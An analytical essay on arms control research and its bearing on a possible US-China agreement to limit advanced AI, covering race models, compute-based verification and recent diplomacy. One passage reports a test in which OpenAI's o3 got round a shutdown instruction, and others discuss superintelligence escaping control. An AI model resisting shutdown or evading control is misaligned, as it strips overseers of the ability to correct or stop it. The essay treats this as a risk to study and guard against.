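*Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis covering 1816 to 1987, compares "peace" treaties, which control the level or quality of armaments, with "war" treaties, which set humanitarian rules for fighting. Tension, measured by the number of serious international disputes, tended to be lower both before and after peace treaties than before and after war treaties. Military spending fell shortly before a peace treaty and rose shortly before a war treaty. After either kind, spending stayed down for about three years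 before governments began building up again.

Koubi (1994), in *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements*, found much the same pattern in military spending between 1816 and 1992. Governments tended to agree on arms limits when their build-ups were already slowing, and the agreements did not lower spending beyond the short run. But international conflict became significantly less frequent after agreements. The two studies cover nearly the same years, so they do not independently confirm each other.

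The slowdown before signing resembles what von Stein found at the IMF, and it fits the claim that arms control follows better relations. There are two reasons for caution. First, governments may spend less because they expect a treaty. If so, the treaty caused part of the change that came before it. Von Stein considered a similar possibility and rejected it, partly because governments behaved best in the year they signed and then slipped somewhat. The return of military spending after three years looks rather like that slip. Second, the comparison with war treaties may mislead. If governments write rules for fighting mostly when they fear a war, tension before a peace treaty could be ordinary and still look low.

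Koubi's finding on conflict is the best statistical evidence that agreements might improve relations. But conflict became less frequent even though spending soon recovered, which does not fit the idea that agreements improve relations by removing weapons. Negotiation itself may have helped, or a third factor may explain both the agreement and the calm that followed. Britain and the United States, for example, would probably have avoided another war for some years after 1817 even without the Rush–Bagot agreement.

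Total military spending is also a poor measure of whether a treaty worked. A treaty can limit one weapon while governments spend the savings on another, and spending can rise after a treaty but still be lower than it would have been without it.

### When do rivals reach agreements?

Vaynman's dataset of about 225 agreements since 1713 includes any written agreement in which actual or potential adversaries restrain their military capabilities or behaviour. She counts the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed on Germany, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which is open to every state. She also includes agreements between states on fairly good terms, because today's allies may become enemies. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often hostile states of similar strength reach such agreements.

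In the 2014 thesis that led to her book, Vaynman used data from 1816 to 2007 to test whether political upheaval makes agreements more likely. She found that leadership changes and public unrest both did, after she controlled for other influences. The kind of monitoring states chose also depended on how cooperative their earlier relations had been, as her theory predicts.

Vaynman's result on leaders is stronger evidence of cause than most in this field. Leaders die or lose office for many reasons unrelated to arms control, so the timing of a change is partly accidental. Her result on unrest is weaker evidence, because the economic trouble behind unrest may also make a government want to save money on weapons. Neither result shows how agreements affect relations, since Vaynman assumes that states can gain from restraint and asks when they agree to it. The result on leaders also does not show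 whether uncertainty or a real change of aims explains the effect.

Other researchers have measured hostility directly. Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, studied pairs of nuclear-armed rivals from 1949 onwards, splitting each relationship into periods by who led the two governments. He used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that regularly go with an outcome. His conditions were nuclear parity, conventional parity, the intensity of the rivalry, and two measures of how similar the countries' nuclear doctrines were.

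Nuclear parity mattered most. It scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means that no pair reached an agreement without parity. Bonin required a score of 0.9 to call a condition necessary. A lack of parity scored 0.91 among periods without agreements. Low hostility was common in both groups, scoring 0.75 among periods with arms control and 0.82 among those without.

Arms control did not steadily increase as hostility fell. India and Pakistan, like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, accepted modest measures while they were very hostile to each other. Washington and Moscow agreed on larger limits when they had rough parity and at least partly similar nuclear doctrines, and calmer relations helped them maintain those limits. Russia and China, and China and India, had calmer relations but very unequal arsenals, and they made no nuclear arms control agreements in the periods Bonin studied.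 The United States and China had neither parity nor similar doctrines in most of the periods studied.

Bonin concludes that Gray is right only if arms control means reducing the number of weapons. This partly supports the weak thesis, since hostility does seem to make agreements shallower, but it does not support the idea that hostility always makes them rarer. However, his sample is smaller than it looks because the agreements his analysis explains come from only two pairs of countries, so his results may reflect the peculiarities of the Cold War and South Asia.

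Risse (2022), in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, tested Gray's paradox on far more countries using votes in the United Nations General Assembly. He coded 1,178 arms control resolutions passed since the Cold War by whether they strengthened or weakened arms control. In his main analysis of about 136,000 votes by 169 countries, having a rival made no significant difference to a government's support for arms control. His estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as small as a less favourable vote on one resolution in every hundred.

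The exception was smaller states whose rival was a major power, which voted less favourably on about two resolutions in every hundred. Risse suggests that major powers can shape agreements to suit themselves, so a weaker rival expects to bear most of the limits. He found no such drop when two major powers were rivals. He argues that a threat makes a government want more weapons, and so less willing to accept a limit, but also gives it a reason to want one that would bind its rival. He thinks these effects cancel out in most cases.

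The results count against the idea that threatened governments oppose arms control in general, but Gray made a narrower claim. A government can vote for disarmament at the United Nations and still refuse to give its rival any advantage in a bilateral treaty. Most resolutions pass by large majorities, so one more favourable vote commits a government to very little. Risse also acknowledges that his main result could mean that rivalry does not affect these votes.

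### Which agreements last?

In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) examined 22 agreements from the end of the First World War to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. He included the INF Treaty because it also covered missiles with conventional warheads. Like Bonin, he used qualitative comparative analysis. He scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, mainly by how long it lasted, whether the parties were still carrying it out, and whether they later went to war and why. He counted 13 as successes, five as partial successes and four as failures.

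His scores show that great-power rivalry predicts failure less well than rivalry combined with national limits, which are numerical limits on a country's total forces.

| Type of agreement | Successes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power rivals, with national limits | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Great-power rivals, without national limits | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| No great-power rivalry | 5 | 1 | 1 |

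Gray could find support in the top row. The two successes were the peace terms that followed the Second World War and the 1990 settlement that reunited Germany, and in both cases the parties had resolved the main political question. The other six were the Versailles system, the Washington, London and Anglo-German naval agreements, INF and CFE. Of these, only the Versailles system had an outside body with real authority to run it. Most of the successes in the middle row limited forces in particular places, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic and the Turkish Straits.

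But Lippert's scores do not measure depth. The INF Treaty gets 0.6 and CFE gets 0.4, although the parties to both destroyed large numbers of weapons. The treaty that keeps the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen free of military bases gets a 1. It has lasted since 1920, but probably requires far less of its parties. Great powers may succeed mostly when they attempt something easy. Lippert also counts later wars against an agreement, which makes good relations part of the definition of success. He partly allows for this by asking whether a war was about the issue the agreement covered, but he admits that the settlements after the Second World War succeeded mostly for other reasons.

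The method cannot explain every case either. The agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine score the same on all four of Lippert's conditions, yet he counts the first two as successes and the third as a failure. In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025), a later version with 19 cases, Lippert found that great-power rivalry did not consistently lead to failure and that giving authority to an outside body was associated with success. The association with outside authority may also be a selection effect, since governments that mean to comply have less reason to fear supervision.

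In a separate comparison, Lippert found that 22 of 29 agreements kept the existing military balance. This fits Gray's complaint that SALT merely recorded the balance, but an agreement that froze both sides' forces would still have considerably restrained a side that was about to overtake the other.

Two other studies did more to address selection. Virginia Page Fortna examined ceasefires after wars between states and allowed for features of each war that affect the prospects for peace, such as its cost and how decisively it ended. She found that peace tended to last longer where the parties created demilitarised zones or accepted peacekeepers. But as Lippert notes, she concluded that agreements dealing only with arms control "do not help maintain the peace". Keeping armies apart may therefore do more for relations than limiting their size.

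Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2016. They used each government's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to join treaties in general. After adjusting for this, they still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result is good evidence that arms control treaties can restrain their members. It is weak evidence about pairs of hostile states, because most members had no nuclear weapons when they promised to forgo them, and many had no nuclear-armed rival.

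### Evidence of cause and evidence of correlation

| Study | Sample | What it measures | Main result | Evidence of cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arms control agreements* | Treaties, 1816–1987 | Spending and serious disputes | Low tension before and after arms limits, compared with rules for war | No, correlation only |
| Koubi | Agreements, 1816–1992 | Spending and conflict | Less conflict afterwards, but no lasting cut in spending | No, though the order of events is suggestive |
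| Vaynman | Agreements between adversaries, 1816–2007 | Whether states reach an agreement, and how they monitor it | Agreements more likely after political upheaval | Some, on what leads to agreements |
| Bonin | Nuclear rivals since 1949 | Whether rivals accept arms control | Parity matters most, and hostile rivals can agree on modest measures | Little, because few pairs signed |
| Risse | UN votes since the Cold War | Support for arms control | No general effect of rivalry | Some, on attitudes but not on treaties |
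| Lippert | 22 European agreements since 1919 | Survival and later war | National limits between great-power rivals seldom last | Little, because depth varies so much |
| Fortna | Ceasefires after wars between states | How long peace lasts | Demilitarised zones and peacekeepers help | Some, after adjusting for the type of war |
| Fuhrmann and Lupu | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Pursuit of nuclear weapons | Members less likely to pursue them | Some, after adjusting for willingness to join |

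None of these studies isolates the effect of limiting arms on relations between hostile states. Koubi's results come closest, but they do not rule out selection. Fuhrmann and Lupu address selection but study a different outcome. The evidence on whether hostility prevents agreements is somewhat better, and it counts against the strong thesis.

### A test that could separate the two

A better study would start with every pair of rivals in every year, including those that never negotiated, because a list of agreements cannot show what happens between rivals that don't reach one. It would measure relations by events other than arms control, such as military disputes and border settlements, for several years before and after each agreement. It would also need a factor that made agreement easier for some pairs than for others but did not otherwise affect their relations.

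New ways of monitoring weapons might serve this purpose. In the 1960s satellites made missile silos easy to count but did little to reveal how many trained reservists a country had. A researcher could compare pairs of rivals whose main weapons became countable with pairs whose main weapons did not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disputes occurred in 30 per cent of years in both groups beforehand, then fell to 20 per cent in the first group and 26 per cent in the second. The new technology is then associated with an extra fall of 6 percentage points. If it also led an extra 30 per cent of the pairs in the first group to sign agreements, and the whole effect came through those agreements, each agreement reduced the chance of a dispute in a given year by about 20 percentage points (6 divided by 0.3).

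This approach is weak because it assumes that satellites improved relations only through the agreements. Satellites might also reassure a government directly, by showing that its rival has fewer missiles than it feared. The researcher could check this by looking at pairs of rivals that gained satellites but had no prospect of an agreement. If their relations improved just as much, there would be no reason to credit the treaties with the improvement.

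A different design could test whether relations have to improve before states can agree. It would compare two weapons that the same rivals discussed at the same time, one easy to count and one hard to count. If the rivals limited only one, the state of their relations could not explain the difference, since it was the same for both. Washington and Geneva do not allow this comparison because both the weapons and the main rivals differed.

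Cases in which a leader died in office can be used to test Vaynman's explanation against Jervis's. If agreements become more likely only after the successor has changed policy on other disputes, a real change of aims is probably responsible. If they become more likely while the successor's aims are still unclear, uncertainty may be enough to explain the increase.

History may not provide enough cases for any of these tests. Vaynman's 225 agreements average fewer than one a year, and many of them are imposed settlements or universal conventions. Most of the deep nuclear agreements are between the same two countries, and each treaty builds on the last, so they are not independent cases.

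## Could a shared danger from misaligned AI replace rapprochement?

A very capable AI system might threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals, whereas battleships and nuclear missiles mainly threatened the other side. Some writers think this shared danger could bring hostile states to an agreement even if their relations don't improve.

The danger comes from misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding good results rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and it may learn to earn the reward in ways they did not want. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a test in which Palisade Research told several models to allow a shutdown. OpenAI's model o3 got round the shutdown in seven of 100 runs, and in 79 of 100 when the researchers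 left out the instruction.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Developers can still correct today's systems. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) count loss of control as the third danger of an AI race, after the familiar ones of falling behind a rival and starting a war. They argue that a system far more intelligent than people could harm them without being hostile. It might use up resources people need, and almost any aim would give it a reason to prevent a shutdown.

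### Why the winner might also lose

If an uncontrolled AI system would harm everyone, the state that builds it first could suffer as much as its rival. Each government then has a selfish reason to prefer that neither builds one, whatever it thinks of the other's plans for Taiwan.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think developers are not on track to solve misalignment in time, have made a detailed proposal based on this argument. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. They make verification central to the plan because they do not expect the two governments to trust each other. They estimate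 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The agreement would have real depth because it would stop work that companies in both countries were already doing. It would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

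In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who want to race must believe superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, since otherwise coming second would be tolerable. But a system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. It would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. Their argument depends on the racers' beliefs, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, like electricity, can reject both the race and their case against it.

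Others have reached similar conclusions. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against the common claim that a rival will build AI if we don't. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the think tank RAND, Root (2026) adds risks such as misalignment to a model of the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

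### The race in numbers

Suppose joint restraint is worth 6 to each of two states, winning a race 10, tying 5 and losing 0. If misaligned AI poses no danger, each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (10 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 5 although both would prefer the 6 from joint restraint.

Now suppose that if either state races, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe that gives both states a payoff of −30. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q*, or 10 − 40*q*. When *q* is above 0.10, this is less than the 6 a state gets from mutual restraint, so a state sure of its rival's restraint would hold back too, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

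However, a state that expects its rival to race should still race. The chance of catastrophe is the same either way, and if there is no catastrophe, racing gets the state 5 instead of 0.

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races (*q*) | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 | No amount is enough |
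| 0.05 | 6 | 8 | 3.25 | −1.5 | No amount is enough |
| 0.10 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | −3 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 6 | −10 | −12.5 | −15 | About 14% |

The last column comes from the same comparison as in the earlier assurance game. When *q* is 0.2, racing and holding back have the same average payoff if the rival is equally likely to do either. Even a large shared danger reduces the need for assurance but doesn't remove it.

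The example assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. Suppose instead that one racer creates a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, but two racers, each skimping on safety to stay ahead, raise it above about 31 per cent. Each state would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced, so neither would need assurance that the other would hold back.

A state may also need far more confidence than the table suggests if it thinks it can prevent its rival from building a system by building its own first. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

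*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, has the most useful model for the question of rapprochement, because one of its variables, the winner's advantage, partly measures hostility. This variable runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The paper puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if the winner has been racing, and measures the harm of losing control relative to the value of a safe win.

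In the model, when two evenly matched states know roughly what superintelligence would take to build and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause can hold only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the winner's advantage is 0.7, the threshold falls to about 0.8. Better relations that reduced the winner's advantage this much would therefore halve the danger needed for a pause. Danger can partly replace rapprochement in this model, but hostile states need more of it than friendly ones to pause.

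The model also allows a state that is well behind to keep racing after the leader has paused, because the pause is its best chance to catch up. Fear of catastrophe then restrains the leader first, which is what American opponents of a pause worry about.

### What if only one side is afraid?

Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the danger they perceive. Suppose that in the worked example Washington puts *q* at 0.2 and Beijing puts it at 0.05. Beijing expects 8 from racing alone and 6 from joint restraint, so it races. Washington anticipates this and races too, because it expects −2 from racing and −6 from holding back alone, even though it thinks the race has a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster.

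The American government could just as easily be the less worried one. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, while the Trump administration has promised to remove regulations that stand in the way of winning.

Experts disagree about the danger, so they cannot settle the question for politicians. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all. Politicians also have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss the danger as science fiction.

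The severity of a catastrophe matters as much as its likelihood. A government that puts the harm at 300 instead of 30 would prefer joint restraint once *q* passed about 1.3 per cent. If the military power and economic growth expected from AI made winning worth 20 instead of 10, the threshold in the original example would rise from 10 to 28 per cent. Restraint may also be worth less than 6, since it means giving up possible benefits in medicine and industry. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing such benefits, and that the United States would give up its lead.

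Even if two governments both feared misaligned AI, they might have trouble convincing each other of it, because a government that felt no fear could still talk about extinction in the hope that its rival would slow down. In Kydd's terms, opening a large data centre to inspectors would be a costlier signal than talk.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or a clear experimental result could change opinions quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. But in 1963, after that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted measures against accidents while they went on building missiles. A frightening AI incident could have the same mixed effect, especially if each government blamed the other's engineers and concluded that its own would do better.

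### Gray's argument applied to AI

Dodge and Hochberg apply Gray's view to AI. "Tech-races are about politics," they write, adapting the title of his article on arms races. They argue that the United States and China want fundamentally different world orders, and that each wants AI because it gives a state more power to shape that order. In their view, Beijing favours international rules on AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will bind American companies, and because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They think there is "essentially zero" chance that a treaty would limit the most advanced work in autocracies. They want the United States instead to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and talent, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

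Even if much of this is true, it does not rule out an agreement. A government can want to displace the United States and still not want to lose control of its own AI. Dodge and Hochberg come close to this point. They cite the shutdown experiment, say that AI is, in layman's terms, developing "a mind of its own," and call it incredibly important to control the spread of such systems. Yet they do not count loss of control as a risk of going faster, although an American system could escape control as easily as a Chinese one.

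Their account of China's motives is a stronger objection, since it describes the lagging state in Roussel and colleagues' model. But a country that is behind may also accept a real limit, as the Soviet Union did when the ABM Treaty closed off a contest it was losing. Whether China kept to such a limit would depend on the chance of detection. Dodge and Hochberg think detection is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They disclose in a footnote that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is a general one about AI and does not examine any particular inspection scheme.

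It is also hard to reconcile with their own policy. To deny China advanced chips, Washington has to know where the chips are, and Dodge and Hochberg show that it often does not. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying about the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If governments can fix these leaks, they can use the same methods to check an agreement. Otherwise, export controls will fail too, though a partly evaded export control does less harm than a treaty that only one side obeys.

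### Why dual use makes checking intrusive

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe describe the verification problem more carefully. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they also ask how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the two versions look alike, and they learn more secrets in the process when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe applied this analysis to 24 technologies.

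| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to limits | Warships and aircraft: limits are possible with satellites or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: states accept intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

They expect AI to fall into the bottom right corner, which they call the "dead zone". A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and governments will not want to show that code to a rival because the rival could learn about many other weapons and products from it.

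Anti-satellite weapons are their best evidence. In 1978 the Carter administration set out to ban them, but many spacecraft built for other purposes could also disable a satellite. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to show that it was harmless. In June 1979 the two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles, but they had made little progress on space weapons. Relations between them were the same in both negotiations, so the different outcomes probably came from the difficulty of verifying a ban on space weapons, although negotiators had also been working on SALT II for much longer.

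Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be much easier to identify than AI in general. It would need the largest data centres, and nothing in the economy would depend on the system before it was finished. They concede that arms control for all AI would probably fail. They also note that their argument weakens if developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites.

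They may exaggerate the separation. Private companies train the most advanced general-purpose models for ordinary customers, and defence contractors have partnered with those companies, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A government could describe almost any step towards superintelligence as commercial product development.

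A cap on the size of training runs avoids part of this problem because it covers civilian and military systems alike. Inspectors would not have to judge what a model was for, just as they did not have to count permitted missiles under the INF Treaty, which banned the whole class. But because the cap is so broad, Washington and Beijing would have to give up the economic value of the next generation of models as well as the military value.

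Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states behave instead of what they can build. Governments could agree, for instance, not to attack each other's power grids with AI, and respond if one of them broke the agreement. They acknowledge that a state could respond only after the damage was done. A late response might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be little use against an AI system that nobody could switch off.

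### What inspectors could check

Proposals for verification mostly focus on computer chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues would trace existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

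Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several methods. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of that work on computers both sides trusted. Engineers could also restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, so that each group could answer users' questions but not join the others in a large training run.

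Baker and colleagues group the options into six layers. One uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could detect cheating even if the others failed. Only the last three are close to ready, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues think a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more research.

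Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of work, but they think physical inspections could often be used instead. An early agreement would then be possible, but it would have to be more intrusive. Foreign inspectors with continuous access to a data centre could learn about its customers, its security and perhaps its models. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, deterring cheating might then require a higher chance of detection than either side could safely allow. Devices that report only whether a rule has been broken would ease this problem, but engineers have yet to build or test most of them.

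Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, but no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system is dangerous. They conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control, and favour confidence-building measures, in which countries share information without accepting limits. Inspectors can measure chips and electricity, so a cap on computing is easier to check than a ban on dangerous systems. But a cap works only if computing power is a good guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, although new ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

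### How long could a pause last?

An agreement that both sides can check today might become harder to enforce each year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop developing stronger AI but keep adding chips. If the follower starts cheating when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits a year, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond as the pause continues.

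Gan's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma because he sets the danger too low for fear alone to deter cheating. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if the other side catches it in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent. As the time available to catch cheating shrinks, the two countries must spend more on monitoring to keep the chance that high. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each gains from the pause.

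In the example this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last for 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the model leaves out the secrets that monitoring might reveal. The figures are still discouraging for plans such as the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which includes a five-year pause. A limit on new chips would help, because growth in computing shortens the time for a response. In Gan's model, it is also a stable outcome for both governments to race, so they might not choose an agreement even if it were workable.

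Governments would also want to know how the limits would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews earlier agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. None included a test for deciding when the treaty had done its job and could lapse. Their provisions for ending mostly covered parties that wanted to leave early.

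Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new international body would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed end date alone would be easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race. If experts decided instead, the limits might match the danger more closely, but governments may refuse to let outsiders decide when they can resume. Finke would also allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of an advanced data centre has taken so far. Both the ABM Treaty and the Washington treaty required longer notice.

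### Which earlier agreements would AI limits resemble?

Proposals for AI agreements vary as much as earlier arms control agreements did. Sharing methods for keeping AI systems under control would resemble Washington's 1962 effort to encourage the Soviets to put locks on their nuclear weapons. Each side gains if the other's system is less likely to escape control, and neither gives up much power. The precedents suggest that hostile states can cooperate in this way.

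The motive for a cap on AI training is a common danger, like the fallout that helped produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But that treaty let testing continue underground, while a serious cap would stop both countries from building something they expect to make them stronger. In that respect it is closest to the ABM Treaty, which limited a technology before either side had fully deployed it. The inspections would have to go further than those of the INF Treaty.

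The ABM Treaty shows that enemies can accept a limit of this kind, but Congress already doubted that the American defensive system was worth its cost. Advanced AI has more support than that system did. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes that will accept a cap only if he also believes that the winner could lose control of its AI.

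## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to limit the capability of any AI system. Over the same period their relations went from wary contact to a trade war and then to three friendly summits, so the timing of the agreements is a small test of whether agreements follow better relations.

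The table sorts the steps by type. A rule of conduct restricts what a government does with its AI systems, while a limit on capability would restrict what it can build.

| Date | Step on AI | Relations at the time | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First government talks on AI, in Geneva | Regular contact, but new American tariffs the same day | Talk |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear weapons | China had broken off nuclear talks in July | Rule of conduct |
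| 2025 | None | Trade war, then a truce in the autumn | None |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit, which helps lead to closer contact on AI risks | Truce in force | Talk |
| September 2026 | Washington summit sets up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Truce extended, but new accusations of copying | Talk and incident notification |
| November 2026 | In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agree to keep humans involved in major military action, by the American account | Warm summit, but new limits on chip sales | Rule of conduct |

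### Talks under Biden

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The delegations issued no joint statement. Biden announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars the same day.

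On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had broken off nuclear arms control talks only four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan, so this is a fair example of rivals agreeing before relations improved. But the statement required little change from either side. The United States had already adopted the rule as its own policy in 2022, and there was no public sign that China planned to let AI make the decision. Neither government offered the other a way to verify compliance.

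### From trade war to state visit

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by April he had raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China answered with tariffs of 125 per cent and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Trump and Xi agreed a one-year trade truce in South Korea that October. They made no agreement on AI that year.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) lists the combined results of the first two summits: new bodies to manage trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027, and better communication on AI risks. The specific AI arrangements date from September.

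On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The agencies objected to distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

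Eight days after the accusation, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. On 20 September he met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

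Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

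*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the wording each government published, which is almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and announced that both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text still called it AI.

### What the incident channel can do

The channel does not limit AI capabilities, so each government can keep training whatever models it likes. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) confirms that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

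Even as a warning system, the channel is unfinished. Bessent wants each side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Private companies also run the most advanced American models, so Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents that the companies have noticed and reported. The Cold War hotline did not have this problem, because governments controlled the missiles.

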